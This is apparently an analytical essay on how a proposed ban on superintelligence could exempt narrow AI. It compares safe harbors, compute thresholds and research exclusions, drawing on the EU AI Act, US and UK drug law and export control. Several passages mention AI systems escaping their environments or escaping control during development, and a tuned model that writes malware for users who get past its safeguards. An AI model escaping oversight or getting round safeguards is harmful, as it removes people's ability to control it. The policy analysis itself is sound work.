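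- guaranteed safety, security and controllability, shown by mathematical proof or by a risk analysis that finds a negligible level of expected harm

To claim one, the developer would prepare a safety case, which is a documented, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An agency, or an auditor credentialed by one, would have to approve it. The compute harbor is much simpler because the developer only has to supply credible estimates of the system's training compute and maximum running speed. The hospital would surely choose the compute harbor. Its tumor model is also narrow and passive, but proving that would cost much more than estimating its compute and speed.

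Under each of these harbors, liability reverts to the ordinary kind, which in the United States depends on fault, so the hospital would still have to pay a patient it harmed through carelessness. The harbors also don't apply to the criminal offenses in the proposed bans. A legislature could reuse Aguirre's conditions for those offenses, but it would have to say that meeting them prevents a conviction.

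A safe harbor for narrow systems lets developers know in advance whether they are exempt from strict liability. It would otherwise be redundant, because strict liability applies only where all three properties are strong, which already excludes narrow systems. Aguirre wants developers to show that powerful models are safe enough, and would treat uncontrollable general AI as abnormally dangerous without a safety case. He leaves it to later standards to guide courts when a developer has not claimed a harbor. This gap matters to small developers because they are the least likely to have claimed one.

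As regulations take effect, complying with them would become the safe harbor. Aguirre's tiers, from RT-0 to RT-4, are based on how many of the three properties are strong.

| Tier | Systems | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
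| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level, and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees bounded risk, plus requirements such as a kill switch that nobody can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in operation | Prohibited | Prohibited |

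The tumor model would be in RT-1, since it is as good as an expert at one task. Its training would not need approval, but national authorities might require a safety case in each country where it could be used. An earlier, stricter version, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), required every RT-1 system to pass safety audits by national authorities, and it put AlphaFold in that tier. A research group that wanted to share a protein model with colleagues in 30 countries could have faced 30 audits. Aguirre's wording, published a month later, would let authorities require nothing of such a group.

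The caps in RT-4 are meant to prevent superintelligence and would stay until an international agreement lifted them. No safe harbor exempts a developer from them, however narrow its system. Aguirre set the training cap above the compute used for any system that existed in March 2025, and narrow systems usually need far less, so the cap would have affected few developers of specialized products. He sensibly treats the caps differently from the other rules because prohibitions should be defined as crisply as possible, while gray areas belong with systems that regulators manage instead of banning.

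The passivity harbor is probably the weakest of the five. Aguirre concedes that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. A chatbot that only answers questions may become an agent once somebody connects it to a program that carries out its answers. The words "even under modest modification" address this risk, but they also mean a very capable general model could rarely qualify as passive.

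### What MIRI and ControlAI would allow

The limit for Aguirre's compute harbor could be as high as 10^26 FLOP, but other proposals set much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP everywhere. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. A general model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP could qualify for Aguirre's harbor, but it would be at five times the American bill's threshold for a pause and 50 times MIRI's limit.

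Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who would check in person that the developer used only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, a developer would need no approval. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach that level, so a hospital could probably train a tumor model without telling anyone. Further training of models that existed before the agreement would be limited to 10^23 FLOP.

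Article IV of the draft allows carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the head of the agreement's technical body considers safe. A carve-out could let a developer exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or give it a presumption of approval in the middle band. The technical body "may authorize" a carve-out but does not have to, and the United States or China could veto it, so a car company could not rely on the clause until the body had granted a carve-out.

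Article VIII is more permissive about research, restricting only work that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or undermine verification of the agreement. It permits and encourages work on specific applications, such as medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling and robots for particular tasks, as long as the work does not advance general cognitive capabilities. Researchers could ask a Research Controls division where the boundary lies, and the division would have to respond, much as an agency does with an advance ruling. But the answer might not last, because the same division could modify the definitions, and the head of the technical body could impose urgent changes that take effect immediately for 30 days.

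Scher and colleagues hope for "negligible collateral damage outside of AI", but accept that restrictions within AI may have to be somewhat broad. They also admit that their definition of AI may be too broad, and say it should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. Even researchers doing permitted work would feel some effects. Governments could interview people in fields close to the restricted ones, track where they work, and place auditors in organizations whose projects are hard to tell apart from restricted research. Young scientists might well avoid a lawful specialty because it is audited.

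ControlAI, which is behind the British bill, also says that it wants specialized AI to continue. Its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a submission to the White House, says the United States could safely build many kinds of "tool" or "narrow" AI, for uses from cancer research to national security, but it contains no exemption for them. Narrow systems would benefit mainly from the thresholds, since a developer would need a training license only above 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model would also need a license, and would have to declare the application's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the application was substantially similar to one already licensed and did not significantly increase capability.

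Some prohibitions would also apply below the thresholds. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* lists four: superintelligence, systems without a safety case for their dangerous capabilities, systems that can escape their designated environments, and AI systems that improve or develop other AI systems. If a developer broke these rules, a regulator could delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. The hospital's coding agent improves another AI system, so the last prohibition would apply to it even though the tumor model is small.

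*A Narrow Path*, ControlAI's longer plan for preventing extinction by AI, would limit this prohibition to "found systems", meaning those that a computer finds through mathematical optimization, and not code that people write. This exempts a great deal of ordinary software, so a programmer could still use AI to improve a payroll program. But optimization also produces nearly all useful AI today, including ChatGPT, as one reader objected when the plan came out. The tumor model is a found system too, so the definition wouldn't exempt the hospital's overnight runs. MIRI's draft is better on this point because its rule depends on what kind of AI the research advances.

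### Five tests and six hard cases

The proposals disagree partly because they look at different features of a system. An exemption could depend on the system's purpose, its training data, its compute, its measured capability or its autonomy. For the comparison below, a system passes if it meets the following conditions:

- Purpose: its maker built it for a listed field, such as medicine, transport or mathematics.
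- Training data: all its data came from that field.
- Compute: its training took less than 10^25 FLOP, including the training of any model it builds on.
- Capability: tests find no precursor abilities, such as hacking, designing weapons or automating AI research.
- Autonomy: a person approves every step that has consequences outside the computer.

| System | Purpose | Training data | Compute | Capability | Autonomy |
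|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Self-driving car | Pass | Usually pass | Probably pass | Pass | Fail |
| General model tuned for medicine | Pass | Fail | Usually fail | Probably fail | Pass if it only gives advice |
| Virology model | Pass | Pass | Probably pass | Fail | Pass |
| Theorem prover | Pass | Depends on its origin | Depends on its origin | Uncertain | Pass |
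| Coding agent that improves AI training | Disputed | Fail | Usually fail | Fail | Fail |

AlphaFold is an easy case, which any well-drafted exemption would cover. Aguirre notes that it took about one hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so it falls far below every threshold in these proposals. It predicts the shape of a protein and takes no action.

The self-driving car fails only on autonomy, because no passenger approves each of its actions. The exemption therefore can't require human approval for every system. Aguirre would leave such cars under the regulations they already face. He also points out that driving is less narrow than it looks, since a car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. A manufacturer might therefore start from a general model, and its car would then also fail on training data and perhaps on compute.

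A general model tuned for medicine passes a test based on purpose, but its purpose is a poor guide to what it can do. Tuning usually leaves most of its other abilities in place, and the model may still write malware for anyone who gets past its safeguards. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) observes that policymakers developed many regulatory tools for task-specific AI, so those tools carry assumptions about what AI systems are like. The purpose test seems to be one of these tools, and it works for a pacemaker, which can't do much else. ControlAI warns in its submission of a company that develops a dangerous general model but seeks approval for only one narrow use.

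Lawmakers could treat the model's developer and its users separately. A hospital that drafts reports with a tuned model could be exempted based on its purpose, because it neither created the model's general abilities nor uses them. The company that trained the underlying model would remain under the ban. Tuning could have its own limit, as in MIRI's draft.

Aguirre describes a mixed design that would also fall between the categories. A developer might spend half of its compute on general training and half on a narrow range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman in its field and have roughly human-level general intelligence to fall back on. It could not qualify for the safe harbor for narrow systems, although Aguirre mentions such designs among the alternatives to building fully general AI.

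The virology model has the opposite problem. It might train only on viral genomes, use little compute and do nothing but answer questions from vaccine researchers. Only the capability test would show that it could help somebody design a more dangerous virus. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive". A system's narrowness is evidence that it will not become superintelligent, but not that it is harmless. The American bill complicates this case by listing help with biological weapons as a precursor, although a virology model is no more likely than AlphaFold to take over the world. It would be cleaner to exempt the model from the ban on superintelligence and regulate it under laws on biological risk. If legislators prefer a single statute for both dangers, they need a short list of fields, such as virology, in which narrow systems are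 not exempt.

Whether a theorem prover passes these tests depends on how it was built. A program that learned only from formal proofs would pass the training-data test and probably the compute test, but one adapted from a large language model might fail both. A prover may work alone for days, which counts as strong autonomy under Aguirre's definition because that includes many-step tasks. Yet its work has no effect outside the computer until somebody reads the proof, which is why the autonomy test above counts only steps with outside consequences. Capability is harder to judge, because better mathematics can lead to better methods of training AI. But Aguirre also hopes that AI-powered proof software will one day verify that humans can shut a system down, so a ban that deterred work on theorem provers would hold back one of the tools its supporters want.

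The coding agent does worst on these tests, though the purpose test gives no clear answer. A hospital uses the agent to find tumors sooner, but a prosecutor could argue that the purpose of the overnight runs is AI research. The agent usually runs on a large general model, so it fails on data and compute. It also works without approval and automates AI research, both of which count against it. Yet using it to work on a tumor model does not bring the hospital any closer to superintelligence.

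The hospital differs from an AI company in the system that its agent improves. An exemption could cover automated research on models that are small, trained on data from one field and intended for use only in that field. The main objection is that an agent that found a much better way to train the tumor model might have found a better way to train other models too. Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. The exemption could therefore let the agent adjust settings and select scans, but require the hospital to report any large and unexpected gain in training efficiency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, suggests a similar approach: specifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them through careful analysis.

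The timing of a test matters nearly as much as its accuracy. A developer can settle a system's purpose, data and compute before starting work, but can measure its capability only after building it. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new system will be able to do. A test is not much help to directors who face prison terms if the result comes after the offense. A system's autonomy can change after deployment, when somebody connects it to new tools.

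Compute is the easiest to check, but developers can do more with the same amount over time. If progress continued for two years at the rate Scher and colleagues report, a developer could achieve with 10^26 FLOP what previously took 9 × 10^26, which is almost Aguirre's cap. The limit for an exemption based on compute alone would therefore have to fall, and developers would need notice of each change.

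No single test gives a sensible result in all six cases. The best starting point is probably to exempt any system that passes both the compute test and the training data test, unless it belongs to a listed dangerous field. Both tests can be applied before training, and neither depends on the developer's stated intentions. AlphaFold, the tumor model, most self-driving cars and a theorem prover trained only on formal proofs would be exempt without their developers having to ask anyone. The virology model would not be exempt, because its field is listed. The medical model and the coding agent would need separate rules of the kind described above, or an individual ruling.

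### The exceptions in the EU AI Act

The European Union already has a ban with exceptions of this kind, although it isn't a ban on superintelligence. Article 5 of the EU AI Act has prohibited eight practices since February 2025, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

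Most of the exceptions depend on purpose. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person, but they may use it to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. They may use live facial recognition in public places only to search for certain victims or missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each such use also needs prior authorization from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

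The rule on emotions shows the difference between qualifying for an exception and falling outside the definition. A camera that watches a truck driver for signs of fatigue is outside the rule, because the act's preamble treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The trucking company therefore doesn't have to show a safety reason for using it. If the camera looked for anger instead, the company would have to rely on the exception.

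In its February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices, the European Commission interpreted the exception narrowly. An employer that monitors its staff for burnout can't claim a medical reason, even if it wants to help them. Such examples help companies' lawyers by settling common cases in advance. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the act.

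Amendments to the act could add an exception based on safeguards. In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position that would prohibit AI systems that create sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, but not systems with effective measures to stop users from making such images. This exception would suit general image generators, whose makers can't truthfully say they built them for one harmless purpose. A ban on superintelligence could hardly make the same exception for superintelligence itself, because nobody yet knows which measures would be effective.

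The act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers may experiment in this phase with manipulative techniques that Article 5 would prohibit in a finished product.

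Together, these exemptions would cover much of the hospital's work. Its engineers could train and test new versions of the tumor model without being subject to the act, which would apply once doctors used a version on patients. The exemptions would not cover the coding agent, because it is a commercial product already in service, and the act's preamble says that an AI system is not exempt merely because people do research with it.

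A ban on superintelligence could not copy either exclusion as it stands. Article 2(8) makes sense where the harm comes from use, since a manipulative chatbot does little damage before people talk to it. But supporters of a ban fear that a superintelligent system could escape control during development, and this exclusion would let a company train one lawfully as long as it did not put it on the market. Aguirre makes the same complaint about the act itself, which he says would prevent the deployment of superintelligence in the EU but not its development. Article 2(6) has a similar weakness, because an AI laboratory could describe its largest training run as pure science, perhaps sincerely. A research exemption for this kind of ban has to limit what researchers may build, for example by capping compute, regardless of their motives or how close they are to selling a product.

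## Exemptions in drug law

No court has yet applied an exemption from a ban on superintelligence, but drug law has used a similar arrangement for decades, in which a criminal statute bans substances broadly and then exempts some uses. The main American statute, the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Doctors can't prescribe them. The Congressional Research Service (2025), in *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances*, notes that people may lawfully produce or possess Schedule I drugs only for federally approved research, though religious groups can also petition the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for an exemption.

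### Permission to study a Schedule I drug

The exemption for research is in effect a license, because the research is a crime without it. For example, a psychiatrist needs approval from her institution, her state and the federal government to give patients with depression psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), a review by GAO, the audit office of Congress, sets out these requirements.

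For federal approval, she sends the DEA a protocol that describes the study, the quantity of psilocybin and how she will store it. The DEA passes the protocol to the Department of Health and Human Services, which judges her qualifications and the merits of the study. The DEA checks whether the drug might be diverted to illegal use, and may inspect her safe. Because she will give the drug to people, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must also allow the trial.

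A registration is easy to prove. A court presumes that a person found with psilocybin has no registration until that person produces evidence of one, but a certificate is enough. A hospital that claimed its tumor model was narrow would have no such document and might need expert witnesses.

GAO observed that Schedule I status can make a drug harder to study. Nora Volkow, as director of the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration, and that the difficulty could deter scientists from studying Schedule I drugs. In 2017 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also listed Schedule I status among the barriers to cannabis research. Much of this evidence comes from scientists who would like easier access, so the average wait may be shorter. But abandoned studies are hard to count,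 because scientists who never apply do not appear in the DEA's records.

A drug usually leaves Schedule I after researchers show that it has a medical use, but Schedule I slows that research. A ban on superintelligence could create the same problem. The Statement on Superintelligence would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the technology is safe and controllable, but some experiments that could settle the question would need systems with precursor traits.

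### What the HALT Fentanyl Act changed

Fentanyl is a powerful painkiller in Schedule II, which allows prescriptions. Chemists can alter the molecule slightly to make a new drug that no schedule lists. In February 2018 the DEA responded by temporarily banning a class of fentanyl-related substances, and Congress made the ban permanent in July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), or HALT Fentanyl Act. A substance belongs to the class if its structure differs from fentanyl's by one or more of five kinds of modification, such as replacing a particular ring of atoms with another. The attorney general may publish a list of substances in the class, but unlisted ones are banned too.

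The class includes thousands of chemicals, and nobody knows what many of them do. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics consider the definition too broad, because it may include inactive substances, and too narrow, because it leaves out dangerous opioids with other structures. Some rival bills would have created a quick procedure to lift controls on a substance that turned out to be harmless. The HALT Fentanyl Act has no such procedure, so the DEA would have to use its ordinary rulemaking process.

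Early in the temporary ban, federal courts sentenced only two people for trafficking in these substances in fiscal year 2019 and one in 2020, with several cases still pending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)*. The numbers may be low because the ban kept new variants off the market or because prosecutors had little use for it. Either way, they are a poor measure of the ban's side effects, because a laboratory needs a registration to study any of the thousands of substances even if prosecutors never bring a case.

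Congress tried to limit the burden on research into all Schedule I drugs by creating a new route for starting studies. The route is open if the FDA has allowed the drug's investigational use, or if the health, defense or veterans department conducts or funds the study. The researcher sends a notice with the name and quantity of the drug, the grant or application number, and proof of authorization under state law. Someone already registered for research on Schedule I or II drugs may begin 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to grant a registration or start formal proceedings to refuse one. The researcher may possess only the quantity in the notice, but can send another notice to ask for more.

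The act also lets colleagues at the same institution work under one person's registration, and lets one registration cover several sites in the same city or county. Researchers may make small quantities of a drug for their own studies without registering as manufacturers.

The provision for research already under way may be the most useful one for a future AI ban. When the DEA adds a drug to Schedule I, a researcher already studying it may continue if they already hold a Schedule I research registration and apply within 90 days to cover the new drug. They can keep working until they withdraw the application or the DEA moves to deny it. Suppliers can accept a copy of the application as sufficient evidence that the researcher is allowed to have the drug.

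But this protects only people who are already registered. UCLA's *The HALT Fentanyl Act and Impact on Research* warns the university's scientists that they may not keep fentanyl-related substances without a registration, even if they obtained them before the act. The DEA continues to propose new controls, which can cover drugs with medical promise. According to *DEA Schedule I Proposal Would Criminalize Compound With Breakthrough Therapy Status* (2026), a September press release from the advocacy group Students for Sensible Drug Policy, one proposal would cover a psychedelic that the FDA has designated a breakthrough therapy for postpartum depression.

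The faster route has worked badly so far because the government has not set up a process for using it. The act required rules by January 16, 2026. In February, BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026) reported that the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had issued neither rules nor guidance, and that researchers did not know how or where to send a notice. Three senators later asked the Justice Department whether an electronic portal existed, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ On Status Of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*. The DEA's list of notices from June to early November 2026 includes no rule on the new process.

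The changes took legal effect when the president signed the act and did not depend on new rules. A registered psychiatrist with an eligible study could perhaps mail a letter to the DEA, wait 30 days and order psilocybin, but few university lawyers would advise it, because a mistake could be a drug crime. If a ban on superintelligence exempted researchers who notified an agency, its drafters could avoid this problem by putting the form and the address in the statute, or by having the offense take effect only once the agency was ready to receive notices.

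### The hemp exemption

Hemp and marijuana are the same species, *Cannabis sativa*. Farmers grow hemp for fiber and seed, but until 2018 American law treated most of the plant as marijuana, a Schedule I drug. Congress then passed a farm bill that removed hemp from the definition of marijuana. The bill defined hemp as cannabis, including all its derivatives and extracts, with no more than 0.3 percent delta-9 THC by dry weight. Delta-9 THC is the main chemical in cannabis that makes people high.

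The botanists Ernest Small and Arthur Cronquist proposed the 0.3 percent figure in 1976 to sort cannabis plants into two groups. It works reasonably well for that purpose. A gram of dried hemp flower at 0.3 percent contains 3 milligrams of delta-9 THC, while a gram of marijuana at 20 percent contains 200 milligrams.

A percentage limit works much less well for food, because the permitted amount grows with the weight of the product:

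maximum delta-9 THC in milligrams = 3 × dry weight in grams

A 5-gram gummy can contain 15 milligrams of the drug, or three 5-milligram doses, and a 50-gram chocolate bar can contain 150 milligrams, or 30 doses. Sugar and cocoa butter dilute the drug to a lawful concentration, so the manufacturer doesn't need to hide anything or find an unusual chemical. A customer who eats the whole product still consumes all of the drug in it.

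Other sellers used forms of THC that the limit did not cover. The plant contains only small amounts of delta-8 THC, but manufacturers can synthesize it from other cannabinoids, the family of chemicals that includes THC. A vape cartridge could therefore contain a lot of delta-8 and still meet the 0.3 percent limit for delta-9. Some sellers offered flower rich in THCA, which turns into THC when heated.

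AK Futures, which made "Cake" vapes with delta-8 THC, sued the distributor Boyd Street Distro for selling counterfeits. Boyd Street replied that AK Futures could not own a trademark for an illegal product. In *AK Futures v. Boyd Street Distro* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order against Boyd Street, reasoning that the plain text of the farm bill made the products lawful. Boyd Street had argued that the DEA still considered delta-8 illegal and that Congress had meant to legalize only industrial hemp, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Trademark Protections for Manufacturer of E-Cigarettes Containing Delta-8 THC* (2022). The judges answered that the statute overrode any contrary view of the agency, and that its text did not support the claim about Congress's intent. They added that if Congress had created a loophole by accident, it was up to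 Congress to close it.

The court ruled at an early stage of a trademark suit, on the evidence then available, but its ruling clearly favored sellers. The DEA continued to argue that the exemption covered only chemicals that occur naturally in cannabis, which would exclude a synthetic form called THCO. Another appeals court also rejected that argument, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Federal Definition of Hemp* (2025).

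Congress rewrote the definition of hemp on November 12, 2025. The 0.3 percent limit now applies to total THC, including THCA, and a finished product may contain no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and similar cannabinoids per container. Reed (2026) calculates in *THC ban takes effect in days* that a gummy with 5 milligrams would have nearly 13 times the new limit and a drink with 10 milligrams would have 25 times. The definition also excludes products containing cannabinoids that the plant can't produce, or natural cannabinoids made outside the plant.

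The change was due to take effect on November 12, 2026, but in September Congress postponed part of it, including the limit of 0.4 milligrams, until December 11. Angell (2026), in *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect*, reported that products with cannabinoids the plant can't produce lost their exemption on the original date. THCO products therefore lost the exemption in November, while delta-8, which does occur naturally, keeps it until December.

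Businesses have had to prepare for this without help from the FDA. Congress told the agency to publish lists within 90 days of which cannabinoids the plant can produce and which have effects similar to THC. The agency had not published them by late September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026). A company that uses an unusual cannabinoid could therefore be selling a Schedule I drug before the government has said how it classifies the ingredient.

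The new limit also covers products that don't get anyone high, such as "full-spectrum" oils, which contain mainly the cannabinoid CBD and traces of THC. A 30-gram bottle stays within 0.4 milligrams only if THC makes up less than about 0.0013 percent of it, which is around 225 times stricter than the old percentage. President Trump acknowledged the problem in December 2025 and ordered officials to work with Congress to preserve access to appropriate CBD products. Industrial hemp and research hemp that never enters commerce remain lawful.

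Jonathan Miller of the US Hemp Roundtable, an industry group, told Reed that the limits would eliminate 95 percent of hemp-derived cannabinoid products and more than 200,000 jobs. Kevin Sabet, who leads a group opposed to legalization, answered that the industry had exploited a drafting error. Both may be right. In the seven years between the first definition and the second, a large industry grew up, including farmers and shopkeepers who relied on a court's reading of the law. They now have no grace period for their existing stock. An exemption that is too wide can therefore hurt honest people through the products it lets in and, later, through an abrupt correction.

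### Labels and knowledge under the Analogue Act

Before the class-wide ban on fentanyl-related substances, prosecutors relied mainly on the Federal Analogue Act of 1986. The Act treats a chemical as a Schedule I drug if it is substantially similar to a drug in Schedule I or II and is intended for human consumption. Most courts require similarity in both structure and effect. The consumption requirement in effect exempts chemicals intended for other purposes, which is sensible because laboratories and factories use many such compounds.

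Sellers of synthetic stimulants and imitation cannabis tried to avoid the condition that a substance be meant for human consumption. They packaged their products as bath salts, plant food or incense and labeled them "not for human consumption". A jury could reject the label after considering the price, the advertising and the seller's advice about doses, but the label gave prosecutors one more thing to disprove in cases that were already difficult. The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* notes that the Justice Department has called these cases fact-intensive and burdensome because they raise "complex chemical and scientific issues". In 2018 Congress adopted a rule against this abuse, specifying that such a label is not enough by itself to show that a substance wasn't meant for human consumption.

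Stephen McFadden sold bath salts to a shop in Virginia. The packets had the usual label, but McFadden compared the contents to cocaine and crystal meth. At trial he said he hadn't known the law treated them as controlled drugs. In McFadden v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court held that the prosecution had to prove he knew he was dealing with a controlled substance. Prosecutors could show that he knew the product was illegal under the drug laws, even if he didn't know which chemical it was. Or they could show that he knew the structure and effects that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Analogue Act.

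If a court read a ban on precursors in the same way, a university that stored a model without knowing what it could do would have a good defense to a charge of possession. The hospital would not gain much, because its engineers know that their coding agent trains and tests an AI model, and under the second route their ignorance of the ban would not matter.

A later case, Ruan v. United States (2022), is more promising for the hospital. Two doctors had been convicted of prescribing opioids outside their medical authority. The Supreme Court held that once a defendant produces evidence of authorization, the prosecution must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew or intended that his conduct was unauthorized. An honest mistake about the limits of the exemption can therefore lead to an acquittal, though a jury may doubt that a wildly unreasonable mistake was honest. Legislators could write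 this rule into a ban on superintelligence. A hospital that sincerely believed its overnight runs were exempt would then be safe from conviction, though not from investigation. The rule would help little under a recklessness standard like the one in the American bill, because a board that knew of a serious doubt and went ahead could still be guilty.

### A blanket ban in Britain

The United Kingdom tried to avoid having to ban each new drug that chemists design. The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 makes it an offense, punishable by up to seven years in prison, to produce, supply or import any substance that can affect a person's mental functioning or emotional state by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. That definition alone would cover coffee, so the act exempts caffeine, alcohol, nicotine and tobacco products, medicines and ordinary food, along with drugs that older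 law already controls. Ministers can add exemptions by regulation but can't remove the original ones, which gives breweries and coffee importers lasting assurance.

The act deals with labels better than the American statute did in 1986, because a supplier is guilty if he knows, or is reckless about whether, somebody is likely to consume the substance for its psychoactive effects. Someone selling "plant food" in one-gram bags next to a nightclub would struggle to deny knowing this or being reckless about it. Possession for personal use is an offense only in prisons and similar institutions.

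This act exempts research that an ethics review body has approved and does not require scientists to get a Home Office license. These requirements are much lighter than the American ones, partly because the most notorious drugs remain under the older, stricter law.

Poppers soon showed how hard it is to make a complete list. They are alkyl nitrites, which people inhale for a brief rush and many gay men use to relax muscles during sex. In January 2016 Crispin Blunt, a Conservative member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that he used poppers himself and called the proposed ban "fantastically stupid". Parliament rejected an amendment to exempt them. Two months later, the government's scientific advisers concluded that poppers were not psychoactive under the act anyway, because they widen blood vessels and affect the brain only indirectly. Ministers accepted this, and shops went on selling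 poppers.

In R v Rochester (2018), a case about nitrous oxide (laughing gas), the Court of Appeal held that an indirect effect on the central nervous system is enough to make a substance psychoactive. The advisers' reasoning about poppers is hard to reconcile with that ruling. The official interpretation protected the shops only until a court disagreed with it, whereas a named exemption would have continued to protect them.

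A Home Office review of the act in November 2018 found that more than 300 retailers had closed or stopped selling the new drugs, and that open sale had largely ended. The share of adults in England and Wales who had used such drugs in the past year fell from 0.7 percent in the year before the act to 0.4 percent in the year after it. Use had already been falling, however, so the act may not have caused the whole decline. Street dealers also took over much of the trade, and synthetic cannabis remained a serious problem among homeless people and prisoners. The figures suggest that a blanket ban can close an open market quickly, but they concern illicit drugs and do not measure how much lawful work the ban deterred.

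### Measuring a molecule and measuring a model

Laboratories can measure the THC in a gummy to a fraction of a milligram, and different laboratories should get nearly the same result, so a manufacturer can know before the first sale whether the product is lawful. AI developers can't test a model's abilities this reliably. A model's failure to break into a network is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because it may still succeed with better instructions, more time or different tools. An exemption that required proof of harmlessness would therefore be harder for an AI developer to meet than for a gummy manufacturer.

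Training compute is easier to measure, but measuring the wrong quantity accurately doesn't help much. In the hemp case, the tests for delta-9 THC could be correct while customers were getting high on delta-8.

An AI exemption could also easily repeat the mistake with percentages. Suppose it let a narrow system take up to 5 percent of its training data from outside its field. A model trained on 10 billion tokens (small pieces of text) could then use 500 million outside tokens, probably too few to teach it much else. A model trained on 10 trillion could use 500 billion, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3, a general language model, in 2020. A fixed ceiling on outside data would avoid this, but one set too low could exclude harmless medical models, much as the new hemp limit excludes CBD oil.

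The procedures for research carry over more easily than the definitions. A notice could state how much compute a project will use, as a psychiatrist's notice does for psilocybin, and the developer could begin after 30 days unless the agency objected. A copy of the notice could be sufficient evidence to a cloud company that the customer may rent its computers, which would remove one reason to turn away unusual projects. If a government added a new precursor to its list, the hospital could apply within 90 days and keep running its tumor model while it waited for a decision. Developers should probably not have that right for very large training runs. A drug study that continues for a few months while the DEA considers an application endangers few people outside the laboratory, but supporters of a ban fear that a single training run could endanger everyone.

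## Research exclusions and numerical thresholds in export control

Export law leaves most open research alone. An American physicist usually needs no permission to publish a paper on lasers, even if a foreign army would find it useful, whereas a psychiatrist must register with the DEA before studying psilocybin. For many products, export law uses numerical thresholds, such as the speed of a chip, to determine who needs a license. A ban on superintelligence with a research exclusion and a compute threshold would combine the two methods.

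The main American rules are the Export Administration Regulations, run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). They cover goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses. Explaining controlled technology to a foreign colleague in an American laboratory counts as an export to the colleague's country, so a scientist can break the rules without sending anything abroad. A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in the American superintelligence bill.

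### The exclusion for open research

In the early 1980s the Defense Department worried that the Soviet Union was learning too much from American universities and conferences. In 1982 scientists withdrew scores of unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego after the department objected. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel reported that open science accounted for very little of what the Soviet Union had gained, and that secrecy would slow American research.

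President Reagan settled the policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, unlike proprietary research and industrial development. If national security requires controls on federally funded fundamental research, the government has to classify it. The Reagan administration told agencies to consider classification before awarding a grant or contract, so most researchers would know at the start which rules applied.

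The directive allows no other restrictions "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article of the time, called this phrase a loophole. The loophole was large because the export control laws are statutes.

The export regulations themselves give scientists firmer protection. SLAC's *Fundamental Research*, a guide from a national laboratory at Stanford, explains that the regulations do not apply to technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. Researchers don't have to apply for this exclusion or notify anyone.

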